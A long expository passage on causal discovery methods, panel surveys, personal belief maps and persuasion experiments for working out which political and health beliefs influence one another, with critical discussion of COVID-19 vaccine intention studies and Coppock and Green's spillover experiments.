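PC, Greedy Equivalence Search and the standard version of LiNGAM all require the survey to include every common cause of the variables in it. The earlier example, in which three attitudes correlate without influencing one another, breaks this requirement because the survey omits party loyalty. If loyalty influences each attitude with a strength of 0.7, any two attitudes correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and at 0.33 after controlling for the third. Since neither correlation is zero, PC keeps all three false links.

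Asking about more attitudes slowly weakens the false links, because controlling for the other attitudes partly controls for loyalty, but it doesn't eliminate them. With k such attitudes, the partial correlation between any two is 0.49 / (1 + 0.49(k − 2)), which is 0.10 for ten attitudes and 0.03 for thirty.

Controlling for loyalty would remove the links between attitudes only if loyalty were measured perfectly. If 20% of the variation in the loyalty score is random error, controlling for it still leaves a partial correlation of 0.16 between two attitudes.

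Fast Causal Inference (FCI) allows for latent common causes, which are unmeasured factors that affect two or more of the measured variables. It begins much as PC does but draws weaker conclusions. An arrow from X to Y means X causes Y. A line with arrowheads at both ends means neither causes the other and they share a latent common cause. A circle at the end of a line means the data don't settle whether an arrowhead belongs there. For the three attitudes, FCI would put circles at both ends of every line. This result is correct, but it doesn't help a persuader choose which attitude to target.

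FCI can sometimes establish that two beliefs share a hidden cause. Suppose a survey finds that views on gun control and carbon taxes correlate, and it also records whether people have lost a relative to gun violence and whether a flood has damaged their home. The two experiences are unrelated, losing a relative predicts only views on gun control, and flood damage predicts only views on carbon taxes. If views on gun control influenced views on carbon taxes, losing a relative should predict both. The same reasoning about flood damage rules out influence in the other direction, so a hidden cause must explain the correlation.

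The argument works only if the survey can detect small correlations. If gun violence correlates at 0.2 with views on gun control, and those views influence views on carbon taxes with a strength of 0.3, gun violence would correlate with views on carbon taxes at only 0.06. A survey would need about 2,200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that correlation.

The problem is more fundamental for the Ising model of yes/no answers. *Generalized Network Psychometrics* (2016) describes a proof that this model is equivalent to multidimensional item response theory, a family of models in which hidden traits produce the answers. Test designers use these models to estimate ability from exam answers.

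The proof is short when every link has the same weight ω. Let s be the sum of a person's answers, each +1 or −1. The links contribute exp(ωs²/2) to the probability of a pattern of answers, apart from a constant, and

exp(ωs²/2) = average of exp(√ω × s × z) over a standard normal variable z.

Once z is fixed, this expression splits into a separate factor for each answer, so the answers are independent. The probability of endorsing belief i is

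1 / (1 + exp(−2(τᵢ + √ω × z))),

where τᵢ is the belief's threshold. The links have disappeared, and z now acts as a hidden attitude that influences every answer. (Its distribution across people is no longer exactly normal.) Networks with unequal weights may need several hidden variables.

Both models predict the same probability for any given pattern of answers, but they predict different effects of an intervention. In Bob's network with weights of 0.5, the argument against Obama's competence also lowered the chance that Bob thinks him intelligent, from 78.7% to 64.6%. If a hidden attitude produced the same answers and the argument affected only the judgment of competence, the chance would stay at 78.7%. The best-fitting Ising network can't show which would happen.

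### Feedback, cancellation and measurement error

Most of these algorithms also assume that influence never runs in a circle, so their graphs can show at most one arrow between two beliefs. But beliefs probably often influence each other, as they do in the Causal Attitude Network model. If two beliefs influence each other with a strength of 0.3, a push that would raise the first by 1 SD without feedback raises it by 1 / (1 − 0.3²) = 1.10 SD and the second by 0.33 SD.

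Some methods allow feedback. The Cyclic Causal Discovery (CCD) algorithm tests which partial correlations are zero and returns a set of graphs, some with loops, that could produce that pattern. *Discovering Cyclic Causal Models by Independent Components Analysis* (2012) points out that the set can include graphs that fit the data badly. CCD also assumes no latent common causes. Cyclic Causal Inference (CCI) drops that assumption, and *Constraint-Based Causal Discovery using Partial Ancestral Graphs in the presence of Cycles* (2020) proves that FCI can handle loops without modification under certain conditions.

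| Method | Hidden common causes | Feedback | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC | No | No | Faithfulness |
| Greedy Equivalence Search | No | No | Faithfulness; a score suited to the data |
| LiNGAM (standard version) | No | No | Linear effects; non-normal data |
| FCI | Yes | Yes | A stricter form of faithfulness and no selection bias if there is feedback |
| CCD | No | Yes | Linear or discrete variables; no selection bias |
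| CCI | Yes | Yes | Linear or discrete variables |

CCI seems to suit beliefs best, but it allows for more possibilities, which makes the true graph harder to find. In simulations with loops, *A Constraint-Based Algorithm For Causal Discovery with Cycles* (2018) reports the unexpected result that CCD did better than CCI at the four largest of six sample sizes, although CCI did better when both algorithms used the same rules for orienting links. *Causal Discovery with a Mixture of DAGs* (2019) notes that most cyclic methods assume a distribution that is stable over time and across populations. A survey taken during an election campaign or a pandemic may not meet that condition. Ryan and Dablander (2025), however, show in *Equilibrium Causal Models* that, under certain conditions, researchers can learn about processes within individuals from a single survey.

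Even beliefs that have settled may depend on their history. In simulations from *Idealized Modeling of Psychological Dynamics* (Dalege, Haslbeck and Marsman, 2022), people who cared a lot about a topic kept their first impression until contrary information became overwhelming, then changed their minds abruptly. Two people with the same information could therefore have different attitudes because they received it in a different order.

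Several of the methods assume faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only when the graph implies it. This assumption fails when two effects cancel out. Suppose each SD of fear of measles directly increases willingness to vaccinate by 0.2 SD but also increases fear of side effects by 0.4 SD, and each SD of fear of side effects reduces willingness by 0.5 SD. The total effect is 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0, and an algorithm that assumes faithfulness would remove the link between fear of measles and willingness. Exact cancellation is extremely unlikely, but near cancellation looks the same in an ordinary survey. The trial in which pictures of sick children strengthened belief in a link between vaccines and autism suggests that such opposing effects are possible.

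Accurate measurement matters because the algorithms identify a chain by holding its middle belief constant. If 20% of the variation in answers about vaccine safety (B) is random error, the partial correlation of A and C given B is 0.06 instead of zero. With 2,000 respondents, a test at the 5% level would detect this correlation about 80% of the time. PC would then keep a false link between A and C, and this mistake would be more likely in a larger survey.

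Dablander and Hinne note that an algorithm may be unable to distinguish one answer influencing another from two questions overlapping in meaning. They also cite an objection that these methods assume everyone has the same causal structure. If fear of measles leads some people to favour vaccination, but the influence runs the other way in others, no single causal arrow between the two beliefs is right for both groups.

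### Adding interventions

Researchers can resolve many of these ambiguities by changing the beliefs directly. In the table of effects for A, B and C, raising each belief in turn produces a different pattern for each graph. *Perturbation graphs, invariant prediction and causal relations in psychology* (Waldorp, Kossakowski and van der Maas, 2021) recommends this approach, which biologists use to map how genes regulate one another. If changing A changes C, then A influences C, though possibly through other beliefs.

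Waldorp and colleagues use invariant causal prediction to find the direct influences. If B is the only direct cause of C, the formula that predicts C from B should stay the same whether or not someone has pushed A. The algorithm looks for sets of beliefs whose formula for C stays the same across all the pushes, and keeps the beliefs that appear in every such set. The method requires that no push affects C directly.

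The method was applied to existing data on 11 attitudes to meat. Participants rated all 11, read a hypothetical scenario aimed at one of them, then rated all 11 again. There was a scenario for each attitude. In the results, seven attitudes had at least one link to another. One chain ran from thinking that eating meat is morally wrong to wanting a tax on meat, then to feeling guilty about eating it. Guilt and the belief that animals are inferior to people influenced each other.

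The finding that support for a tax causes guilt is odd, since one might expect guilt to cause the support. The analysis was exploratory and didn't correct for the number of links tested. The scenarios may also have changed several attitudes at once. One described the meat industry's carbon emissions and then asked how this affected the reader's attitude to eating meat, which could have prompted guilt directly.

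### Two models of COVID-19 vaccine intention

Fung and colleagues applied structure learning to 2,477 Americans' answers to a national survey conducted between 21 December 2020 and 4 January 2021. They selected 45 variables, reduced each to at most three levels, and ruled out absurd arrows, such as one from worry about COVID-19 to race. They then ran the PC algorithm and started a score-based search from its output.

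In the resulting graph, 30 variables directly or indirectly influenced the intention to get vaccinated, and 11 of them had statistically significant effects. An ordinary regression on the same variables found 22 significant associations. Fung and colleagues used the graph to calculate how changing one answer would affect a person's intention. Accepting a responsibility to get vaccinated to protect others would multiply the odds of high rather than low intention by 49. The next largest multipliers were 3.2 for expecting to regret not getting vaccinated and 2.9 for no longer believing that the vaccines would be unsafe.

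An odds ratio of 49 would change a group from one willing person for every nine unwilling to about eleven willing for every two unwilling. Fung and colleagues concluded that campaigns should emphasise social responsibility. Their graph also had an arrow from responsibility to beliefs about safety, which they explained as self-persuasion, in which people who feel they ought to get vaccinated convince themselves that vaccination is safe. They suggested that appeals to responsibility might work this way on people who resist direct arguments about safety, which would be a form of indirect persuasion.

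The estimate of 49 probably reflects the overlap between the questions more than the power of such a campaign. Someone who says they have a responsibility to get vaccinated has nearly said that they intend to. People might also decide to get vaccinated first and then describe it as a responsibility, in which case the arrow should point from intention to responsibility.

The graph's treatment of politics is also doubtful. In the graph, party affiliation has little effect on intention, and the strong correlation between them comes mostly from other factors that affect both. One of these factors is getting COVID-19 information from scientists, which the graph shows as a cause of party affiliation. But most people had a party preference before the pandemic began. If party influenced where they got their information, some of the correlation that the graph puts down to shared causes would be an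 effect of party.

All the interventions in this study were calculations on the fitted graph. Fung and colleagues acknowledge that hidden common causes could remain and that several similar graphs could fit the data equally well. They also say that, in their experience with complex graphs and limited data, FCI tends to find hidden causes everywhere, which "is not particularly helpful for practitioners". That may be true, but related beliefs in a survey could in fact have hidden causes everywhere.

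Bronstein, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Willingness to Vaccinate Against SARS-CoV-2*, used Greedy Fast Causal Inference, a method that allows for hidden causes. It first finds a high-scoring graph, then refines it with independence tests and FCI's rules. The researchers applied it to 554 unvaccinated Americans surveyed online in April 2021, repeated the analysis on 1,000 resamples of the data, and kept the most common result for each link.

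The researchers had predicted that belief in conspiracy theories about COVID-19 vaccines would reduce willingness to get vaccinated. The two correlated at −0.61, but the algorithm drew the causal arrow from willingness to conspiracy belief. It identified two direct causes of willingness, the perceived danger of vaccines and the perceived severity of COVID-19. A persuader who trusted this graph would try to change those two perceptions instead of debunking conspiracy theories.

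There are good reasons to doubt the reversed arrow. Bronstein and colleagues compared their model with one in which that arrow pointed the other way, and the difference was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.061). They also cite earlier experiments in which reading conspiracy theories made people less willing to vaccinate. They suggest that influence may run in both directions, which their algorithm can't represent.

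The sample could also have distorted the graph. The study excluded people who had already received a vaccine, about 30% of Americans at the time. Vaccination depends on willingness and other things, such as access, so excluding these people partly holds a collider constant and can create correlations between its causes. The sample was also small for this kind of work. With 554 people and a 1% significance threshold, a single independence test would miss a true partial correlation of 0.1 about 60% of the time.

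Neither study tested its arrows by intervention, though researchers have since tested at least one other belief model this way after learning its structure from data. Surveys that measured conspiracy thinking before the pandemic offer a partial check on Bronstein and colleagues' result. In *Conspiratorial thinking as a precursor to opposition to COVID-19 vaccination*, a conspiracy mindset in 2019 strongly predicted belief in vaccine misinformation in 2021, with a coefficient of 0.87. Reluctance to take a COVID-19 vaccine can't have caused a mindset that people already had in 2019, but it could have led them to adopt particular theories about the vaccine. *Delusion-proneness predicts COVID-19 vaccination behavior* also leaves that possibility open. Long-standing distrust of institutions could also have caused both the mindset in 2019 and the opposition in 2021.

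## Evidence from individuals: repeated surveys and personal belief maps

Surveys that question the same people repeatedly, called panels, help researchers work out which beliefs influence which. One panel let researchers compare people's conspiracy thinking in 2019 with their vaccine beliefs in 2021. Panels also expose a more basic problem with belief networks estimated from a single survey. Those networks come from comparing different people, but a persuader needs to know what happens within one person when a belief changes.

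### Why a correlation across people may describe nobody

Suppose four people rate their support for gun control and for a carbon tax from 1 to 7 in three successive years.

| Person | Gun control | Carbon tax |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 2, 1 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Ben | 3, 3, 3 | 3, 4, 3 |
| Carla | 5, 4, 5 | 5, 5, 5 |
| Dev | 6, 6, 6 | 6, 7, 6 |

In every year, the people who like gun control more also like the carbon tax more, with a correlation of at least 0.98. But nobody's two attitudes move together. When Ana comes to like gun control more in the second year, her view of the tax stays at 2. The between-person correlation, which compares people's averages over the three years, is almost perfect, but the within-person correlation, which compares how far each answer is from that person's own average, is zero.

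A single survey mixes the two. If lasting differences between people make up the same share s of the variation in both attitudes, the correlation in one survey is

s × (between-person correlation) + (1 − s) × (within-person correlation).

With s = 0.8, a between-person correlation of 0.6 and a within-person correlation of 0.1, the survey correlation is 0.48 + 0.02 = 0.50. If the within-person correlation were −0.1, meaning that the two attitudes tended to move in opposite directions, the survey correlation would still be 0.46, so a persuader could hardly use the survey to tell the two cases apart.

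### Separating stable differences from change

How much of the variation in real political attitudes is stable? Brandt and Morgan (2022), in *Between-Person Methods Provide Limited Insight About Within-Person Belief Systems*, used panel data from representative Dutch samples and from American convenience samples (people who were easy to recruit), covering between six months and ten years. They fitted STARTS models, which split each answer into a stable trait that never changes, an autoregressive trait that changes gradually, and a state that belongs to one occasion and includes random error:

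answer of person i in wave t = Sᵢ + Aᵢₜ + Eᵢₜ, where Aᵢₜ = φ × Aᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + new change.

Repeated surveys can separate the stable part of people's answers from the parts that change, because only the changing parts become less correlated over time. If answers one year apart correlate at 0.70 and answers ten years apart still correlate at 0.65, most of the variation must be stable, since gradual changes would have lowered the correlation much more by then.

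Most of the variation came from stable differences between people. Brandt and Morgan computed the between-person, within-person and ordinary single-survey correlations for all their items. The between-person correlations were larger than the within-person ones and sometimes had the opposite sign. The single-survey correlations most closely resembled the between-person ones. In the interview with Grossmann, Brandt said that such correlations show where the dividing lines in society are. He thinks they can't be used to infer which attitudes affect each other, or how a particular person's other views would change after they changed their mind on one issue.

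This is a serious problem for the maps in the previous two sections, but small within-person correlations don't prove that beliefs are unconnected. When people's beliefs hardly change, random error makes up more of the change that a panel records. If half of the variation within people is error, a true within-person correlation of 0.4 shows up as 0.2. But random error doesn't systematically reverse a correlation's sign, so it is a poor explanation for the links that ran in opposite directions. The changes that happen to occur over ten years also differ from the changes a persuader might cause. Ana's record doesn't show what would happen to her view of the tax if somebody gave her an excellent argument for gun control.

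*Using a Cognitive Network Model of Moral and Social Beliefs* (Dalege and van der Does, 2021) provides some contrary evidence from 979 Americans surveyed four times about genetically modified food and childhood vaccines. Correlations that ignored the repeated measurement of the same people almost perfectly matched those that accounted for it (r = 0.98 and 0.97). However, the researchers estimated their networks after removing variation explained by differences between individuals, the variation that dominated Brandt and Morgan's data. Their result may therefore be weak evidence about ordinary survey correlations.

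### What panels add about direction

A common way to look for direction in a panel is the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model. It subtracts each person's own stable level from their answers, which leaves deviations x and y for two beliefs, and then predicts each deviation from the previous wave:

yₜ = a × yₜ₋₁ + b × xₜ₋₁ + error
xₜ = c × xₜ₋₁ + d × yₜ₋₁ + error.

If b is positive and d is zero, people who rise above their usual level on x tend to rise on y by the next wave, but not the reverse. Subtracting each person's stable level also removes the effect of anything about them that stays constant, such as lifelong party loyalty, provided its effect stays constant too. This improves on a single survey, where leaving out party loyalty can create links between every pair of attitudes.

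The subtraction can make an apparent influence disappear. According to PsyPost's *Openness does not predict within-person changes in political beliefs*, Osborne and colleagues used data from more than 17,000 people who had answered at least three waves of a survey. Conservatives scored lower on the personality trait openness to experience, as earlier research had found. But changes in a person's openness didn't predict later changes in their conservatism, or vice versa.

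Albath, Greifeneder and colleagues (2024) followed 55,269 New Zealanders through four annual waves from 2019 to 2022. People who felt they lacked belonging, control, meaning or self-esteem tended to believe more in conspiracies throughout the study. Within individuals, changes in these feelings preceded changes in conspiracy belief, but the effects were small.

Even a lagged effect can be spurious if a common cause changes over time. Suppose someone loses their job. They immediately feel less in control, and over the following year they spend more time in online groups where conspiracy theories circulate. If the job loss affects each outcome with a strength of 0.5, the earlier sense of control and the later conspiracy belief correlate at −0.25, although neither influences the other. Similar cases are common in politics. If party leaders take a harder line on immigration one year and on climate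 policy the next, loyal voters may follow them on both, and immigration attitudes will seem to influence climate attitudes.

The gap between waves also matters. *The within-between dispute in cross-lagged panel research* urges researchers to think harder about the timescale of the process they are studying. If changing one belief affects another within an hour, an annual survey records both changes in the same wave and can't show which came first. If the effect then halves every month, less than a thousandth of it remains a year later. Annual panels are therefore badly suited to detecting the kind of spillover a single conversation might produce.

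*Understanding Individual Belief Change* (2026) uses simulations and political case studies to examine what panel surveys reveal about individuals. Panels can indicate which general model of belief change is more plausible, but they reliably identify who changed only under very narrow conditions. This is a further difficulty for a persuader interested in one person.

Researchers could try to estimate a person's belief network entirely from that person's answers over time. By the usual formula, detecting a within-person correlation of 0.3 with 80% power takes about 85 measurements, or 113 if the analysis controls for 28 other beliefs. Even these figures assume that each measurement is independent of the last and that the person's beliefs vary enough to correlate. Dalege and colleagues, whose 54 networks each described a group's views about presidential candidates, acknowledged that their findings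 did not generalise straightforwardly to individuals.

### Asking people how their attitudes connect

A quicker method is to ask people how their own attitudes fit together. Brandt told Grossmann that when people first suggested this, he thought it would never work, but he tried it out of frustration with the alternatives. *Measuring the Belief System of a Person* (Brandt, 2022) introduced the resulting method, the conceptual similarity task. A participant sees two attitudes, imagines supporting one, and rates how likely they would be to support the other, from 1 (not at all likely) to 7 (very likely). A high rating means the two attitudes go together, and a low rating means they conflict. Repeating the question for many pairs gives a separate map for each person.

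The rating task is tedious. Mapping 10 or 11 attitudes takes between 70 and 100 ratings, and Brandt completed all of the studies himself because he felt he should if he was putting participants through them. At eight seconds per rating, with each pair rated once, 30 beliefs would take almost an hour and 200 would take 44 hours. Larger maps are therefore impractical unless they can be filled in some other way, perhaps by a language model.

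Researchers already estimate part of each personal map statistically. In *Mapping Individual Level Belief Systems*, Cassario and Brandt (2024) used the pair-rating task in four studies of Americans. In the largest, each participant rated a random 75 of 105 possible pairs, and the researchers estimated the rest from the participant's other ratings, attitudes and background, using patterns in the whole sample. So nearly 30% of each map was predicted partly from other people's data.

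The validation results are encouraging but limited. The ratings are consistent with one another and fairly stable over a week. People tend to hold similar positions on attitudes they see as connected. People who know more about politics, follow it more closely or identify more strongly with a party or ideology are more likely to connect liberal positions with other liberal positions, and conservative positions with other conservative ones.

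Grossmann objected that participants may just be reporting what they see in American society rather than their own beliefs. A version of the task that asks about the average American instead of the participant gives roughly the same results. Brandt replied that the ratings probably reflect both, and that this is acceptable because people learn many of their connections by watching which attitudes go together among politicians, friends and colleagues. He added that political knowledge explains only part of the ratings, recalling a correlation of about 0.3.

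That reply explains where the connections come from, but not whether one belief affects another. A person can know that opponents of gun control usually oppose immigration, and rate the pair accordingly, without their view of immigration depending on their view of guns. This is close to Converse's point about ideas that spread in packages. The agreement between people's maps and their positions doesn't show such an effect either, because someone may rate two policies as going together because they already support both.

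The wording is also ambiguous. "Imagine that you support" a policy can mean "suppose we learned that you support it" or "suppose somebody persuaded you to support it", and a persuader needs answers based on the second interpretation. Earlier versions of the task asked about each pair in both orders, which might have revealed the direction of influence. The two sets of ratings correlated so highly that Cassario and Brandt dropped one order in their largest study. People may see most influence as mutual, or they may be judging how well two positions fit together.

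### How a message can redraw the map

As part of the validation, Brandt tested whether new information changes the connections people perceive. Participants read about a farm subsidy policy that they knew little about. Some read that Democrats supported it, some read that Republicans did, and the rest got no party information. As in earlier research, people liked the policy more when their own party supported it. They also began to see a link between their party and farm subsidies. More surprisingly, the party information changed how they connected farm subsidies to almost all the other attitudes in the study, although it mentioned none of them.

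A message can therefore change the links on the map as well as the beliefs. In a simple linear model, a goal belief Y equals w × X, where X is another belief, measured from a neutral point, and w is the link between them. Changing X moves Y by w times the change in X, and changing w moves Y by X times the change in w. If a message created a link of 0.2 between a party and a policy, someone whose attachment to the party is 1.5 SD from neutral would move by 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.30 SD on the policy. If the message instead moved a belief already linked to the policy at 0.2 by 0.40 SD, the person would move by only 0.08 SD on the policy. Where people have strong loyalties, linking an issue to those loyalties may be more effective than changing any belief already on the map.

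A campaign about measles could also backfire if a well-known politician fronts it. Listeners might connect vaccination to the politician's party, and the party's opponents might become less willing to vaccinate. A map drawn before the campaign would not contain the link between vaccination and the party.

The experiment has two limitations. Participants' maps had almost no links to farm subsidies to begin with, and links around abortion or gun control are probably harder to change. The study also measured only perceived links. Showing that the new links influence beliefs would take another experiment, in which people later changed their minds about the party.

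### Are central attitudes more stable?

If connected attitudes keep each other stable, the most connected ones should change least. Cassario and Brandt tested this with personal maps. They measured an attitude's centrality by its average connection to everything else on that person's map. As in group networks, attitudes to the parties were more central than other attitudes, by about 9% of the scale's range. But for about a third of participants something else was most central, and no single issue stood out among them. A persuader relying on the average map would misjudge what is central for these people.

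Two of the studies followed people over time. In one, 536 people gave their views twice, a week apart, on war with Iran, renewable energy funding and enlarging the Supreme Court. The first answer predicted the second with a slope of 0.76 for attitudes that were 1 SD more central than usual, compared with 0.59 for attitudes 1 SD less central. The other study measured 13 attitudes and values three times over four weeks, and its analysis of the last wave included 341 people. The most central attitudes were about 51 percentage points more likely to stay exactly the same than the least central.

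These are large differences. The analysis also allowed for some attitudes being more stable than others for everybody, so a few unusually stable issues can't explain the result. *Central attitudes in political belief systems are more resistant to change* reports greater stability for central attitudes across three panels totaling 2,731 Americans. Still, the connections may not be what keeps these attitudes stable. An attitude that someone cares about a lot may both seem connected to everything and change little. Cassario and Brandt note that they don't test the causal assumptions of the theory they build on. Attitudes that are stable over a few quiet weeks may also still change in response to argument. Brandt and Vallabha (2023), in *Inter-attitude centrality does not appear to reduce persuasion for political attitudes*, found no sign that central attitudes were harder to change by persuasion.

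The results for density, the average strength of all the connections on a person's map, were mixed. Both the Causal Attitude Network model and Brandt and Sleegers's simulations predict that people with denser networks should have more stable attitudes. Density made no detectable difference in the one-week study (a coefficient of 0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.21) but a large difference in the four-week study (0.52, from 0.38 to 0.66).

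Cassario and Brandt suspect that the difference arose because the four-week study covered more salient issues. They doubt that the longer interval explains it, since political attitudes change little over either period. The measures also differed. The researchers in the four-week study had planned to use a continuous score, but most attitudes showed no change, so they counted an attitude as stable only if it hadn't moved at all. Someone who habitually picks the ends of a scale would produce a dense map, and might also be more likely to give exactly the same answer each time. That habit could create a link between density and stability even if the connections between beliefs had no effect on stability.

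### Whether questionnaires fix attitudes in place

Mapping someone's beliefs may itself change them. In Dalege and van der Does's study, the beliefs became more interdependent over the four measurements, which the researchers interpreted as a fall in the network's temperature. The steepest fall came between the first and second measurements, before participants had seen any of the educational material. The pattern of links stayed the same. The researchers concluded that filling in the questionnaire had made people pay attention to their beliefs and make them more consistent with one another, as McGuire's students seem to have done. But the study had no group that skipped the first questionnaire, so it's hard to rule out other explanations, such as people understanding the questions better the second time.

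The conference abstract *Unfreezing attitudes* proposes that a questionnaire can "freeze" an attitude network. In the Ising model, highly involved people resist new information until it is strong enough to flip their attitude. If a questionnaire raises involvement, a message that follows it could therefore have little effect.

Bob's three beliefs about Obama, with links of 0.5, show how this could work. A lower temperature T represents more attention, and the argument against Obama's competence is the same as before. The table gives the chance that Bob endorses each belief before and after the argument.

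| Temperature | Competent | Intelligent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.7% → 52.7% | 78.7% → 64.6% |
| 0.5 | 96.6% → 71.8% | 96.6% → 76.9% |
| 0.25 | 99.9% → 91.3% | 99.9% → 91.7% |

At the lowest temperature, the argument moves the treated belief by only 9 points instead of 26, so the network has largely frozen. The middle row is more relevant to indirect persuasion because the treated belief moves almost as far as it did at first, while the untreated belief falls by 20 points instead of 14. Moderate attention could increase spillover even though a lot of attention suppresses it. We don't know whether a real questionnaire has either effect, and the numbers depend on the weights chosen for Bob.

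The abstract proposes a trial with seven groups to find out. Four form a standard design in which people get a questionnaire and then the message, only the message, only the questionnaire, or neither, before everyone answers a final questionnaire. A fifth group would answer the first questionnaire well before the message, to test whether the freezing wears off. The last two would test whether answering questions right after a message preserves its effect, by comparing people who answer both immediately and later with people who answer only later. The abstract reports no results. The question matters for research on spillover because Brandt's own persuasion experiments map people's beliefs in one session and try to change them in the next, so the mapping could alter the effects the experiments are meant to measure.

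## Experiments that change one belief and measure related ones

Most of the evidence so far comes from beliefs that nobody tried to change. Experiments can test a link more directly by randomly assigning some people to receive a message about one belief, A, then asking everyone about A and a related belief, B. Random assignment should make the groups alike in party loyalty, distrust of doctors and anything else that could make A and B correlate. If the groups differ on B by more than chance would explain, the message caused the difference.

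But an effect on B doesn't show that the change in A caused it. The message may have reached B by another route.

### When one message reaches both beliefs

In *Assessing the Breadth of Framing Effects*, Hopkins and Mummolo (2017) asked 3,318 American adults how much the federal government should spend on crime, terrorism, health care, economic stimulus and aid to the poor. Three quarters of them first read short arguments attributed to an unnamed senator. The argument about crime raised support for spending on terrorism by 2.97 points on a 100-point scale, which looks like spillover, but it raised support for spending on crime by only 1.68 points, which could be chance.

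In standard deviations, those effects are 0.12 and 0.08. For the whole change to have come through views on crime spending, the link would need a strength of 1.5. A causal link that strong would normally imply a correlation above 1, which is impossible. The gap between the two effects may be noise (p = 0.31), but the content of the arguments could also explain it. Hopkins and Mummolo wrote both the crime and terrorism arguments around the idea that people should give up some liberty to prevent violence before it happens. A reader who accepts that idea can apply it to terrorism without first changing their mind about the crime budget.

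The argument against government health care similarly moved views on health spending by 2.22 points and views on stimulus spending by 2.71. The health care and stimulus arguments both ended by questioning whether the government could manage anything so complicated. None of the 14 other effects on untreated topics was significant. For example, the terrorism argument moved views on terrorism spending by 3.99 points and views on crime spending by 0.36.

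In their supplementary materials, Coppock and Green (2020) count how many causal explanations fit each possible result. They consider a message, a treated attitude, an untreated attitude and an unmeasured belief system, such as an ideology, that may influence both attitudes. Their assumptions allow 32 causal graphs, and in 17 of these the message would affect both attitudes. Coppock and Green call this dynamic constraint only when the message works through the belief system, as it does in eight of the 17. A direct effect of the treated attitude on the untreated one would serve a persuader just as well, and ten of the 17 graphs include one. In the other seven, changing the treated attitude by some other means would not change the untreated one.

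A null result, where only the treated attitude changes, is easier to interpret, because only three of the graphs produce it and the change doesn't spread by either route in any of them. But two opposing effects could still cancel out, as fear of measles and fear of side effects might.

### Why mediation analysis doesn't solve the problem

Researchers often try to separate the routes with mediation analysis. The usual version fits two equations,

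A = a × message + error
B = c × message + b × A + error,

and calls a × b the indirect effect, the part that passes through A, and c the direct effect. Random assignment secures a, because it makes the groups comparable. It doesn't secure b, which comes from comparing people within the same group who hold different views on A. Nobody assigned those views at random.

Suppose a message raises A by 0.4 SD and directly raises B by 0.2 SD, and A has no influence on B. Party loyalty influences both, so A and B correlate at 0.5 within each group. The regression estimates b as 0.5, which makes the indirect effect 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and the direct effect 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. The analysis would wrongly attribute the message's whole effect on B to A.

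The assumption that rules this out is called sequential ignorability. It requires that the message be as good as randomly assigned, and that people's views on A be as good as randomly assigned among those who got the same message. Coppock and Green call the second requirement implausible for political attitudes, since whatever shapes a person's belief system probably shapes both attitudes.

Researchers can instead treat the message as an instrument, which in the simplest case means taking the spillover ratio as the effect of A on B. This avoids comparing people who chose different views, but it works only if the message affects B solely through A. In the example, it would give 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5, which is equally wrong. Using several quite different messages about A would help. If they move A by very different amounts and the ratio stays the same, a direct effect on B is less plausible, because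 each message's direct effect would have to be proportional to its effect on A.

### Four op-eds and sixteen opinions

Coppock and Green's own experiments mostly produced null results. In the first, people read one of four opinion pieces or none. The pieces, which had run in national outlets, argued for funding transport through user fees, replacing the tax code with a flat tax, moving veterans to private insurance, and appreciating what Wall Street does for the economy. Everyone then answered 16 questions, four on each topic. All four pieces took libertarian positions, and most complained about wasteful or intrusive government, so someone persuaded that politicians waste money on railways could easily have applied the same reasoning to veterans' health care.

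Coppock and Green ran the experiment on 3,001 workers from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and on 2,524 people from the survey marketplace Lucid. They also recruited 2,181 people they called elites, including congressional staff, journalists and political professionals. The effects in the table are averages, measured in standard deviations.

| Sample | Effect on treated topic | Effect on other topics | Spillover ratio (95% interval) | Average correlation between topics |
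|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | 0.42 | 0.004 | 0.8% (−8.1% to 8.7%) | 0.06 |
| Elites | 0.22 | 0.01 | 6.4% (−25.7% to 26.2%) | 0.22 |
| Lucid | 0.245 | −0.02 | −9.4% (−24% to 5%) | 0.00 |

Of the 48 effects on treated topics, 39 were significant, compared with 9 of the 144 effects on other topics. Chance alone would produce about seven significant results among the 144, and none of the nine remained significant after correction for multiple testing. A month later, the opinion pieces still had some effect on their own topics, but opinions on the other topics had not moved to match.

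The published article gives a pooled spillover ratio of 1.4%. *Errata*, a list of corrections on Coppock's website, changes this to −1.7% and keeps the interval of −8% to 6%. The interval comes from random resampling without a fixed seed, so its endpoints vary a little from run to run. Both ratios are close to zero, so the correction doesn't affect the conclusion.

Coppock and Green conclude that these attitudes were not dynamically constrained. The last column of the table matters as much as the others for mapping beliefs. If every correlation between topics were entirely causal and ran from the treated topic to the untreated one, the spillover ratio would equal the correlation. The ratio would then be 6% on Mechanical Turk, 22% among elites and zero on Lucid. All three values lie inside the intervals. On this simple calculation, the experiment couldn't distinguish fully causal links from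 links that weren't causal at all.

Random error in people's answers makes the test somewhat stronger. Error weakens the correlation between two questions, but it shrinks the two effects in the same proportion, so their ratio stays the same. If half the variation in the answers were error, the predicted ratios would double to 12% and 44%, and both would fall outside the intervals. Single survey questions are often noisy, so the results are some evidence that the correlations between these topics were not wholly causal. Even with that much error, the test would not have detected links that were half causal.

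Coppock and Green point out that weak correlations needn't mean weak spillover. A message could raise two uncorrelated attitudes by the same amount in everyone, and they would remain uncorrelated. But a persuader using a map drawn from the survey would have had no reason to expect this. The op-eds show that a shared theme of distrust in government isn't enough for an argument about trains to change views on taxes. They provide less evidence about beliefs that a map would show as strongly connected, which is why Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt used estimated networks to predict where change should spread.

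### Closer pairs of beliefs

Coppock and Green's second experiment used opinions that correlate much more strongly, at about 0.3 to 0.7. They asked 1,087 people whether employers should have the right to refuse to hire gay men and lesbians. Half saw a version about employers "who have deeply held religious convictions". The extra words raised agreement by 0.44 points on a seven-point scale, and by 0.41 in a replication with 2,954 people.

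Participants then answered four more questions, about officials who object to issuing marriage licences to same-sex couples, a constitutional ban on same-sex marriage, football coaches leading prayers, and compulsory school prayer. Their answers did not clearly move in the expected direction on any of the four. In the replication, people who had seen the religious wording were 3.8 percentage points less likely to excuse the officials. The article's table marks this effect as significant, though the text describes the effects on all four questions as insignificant.

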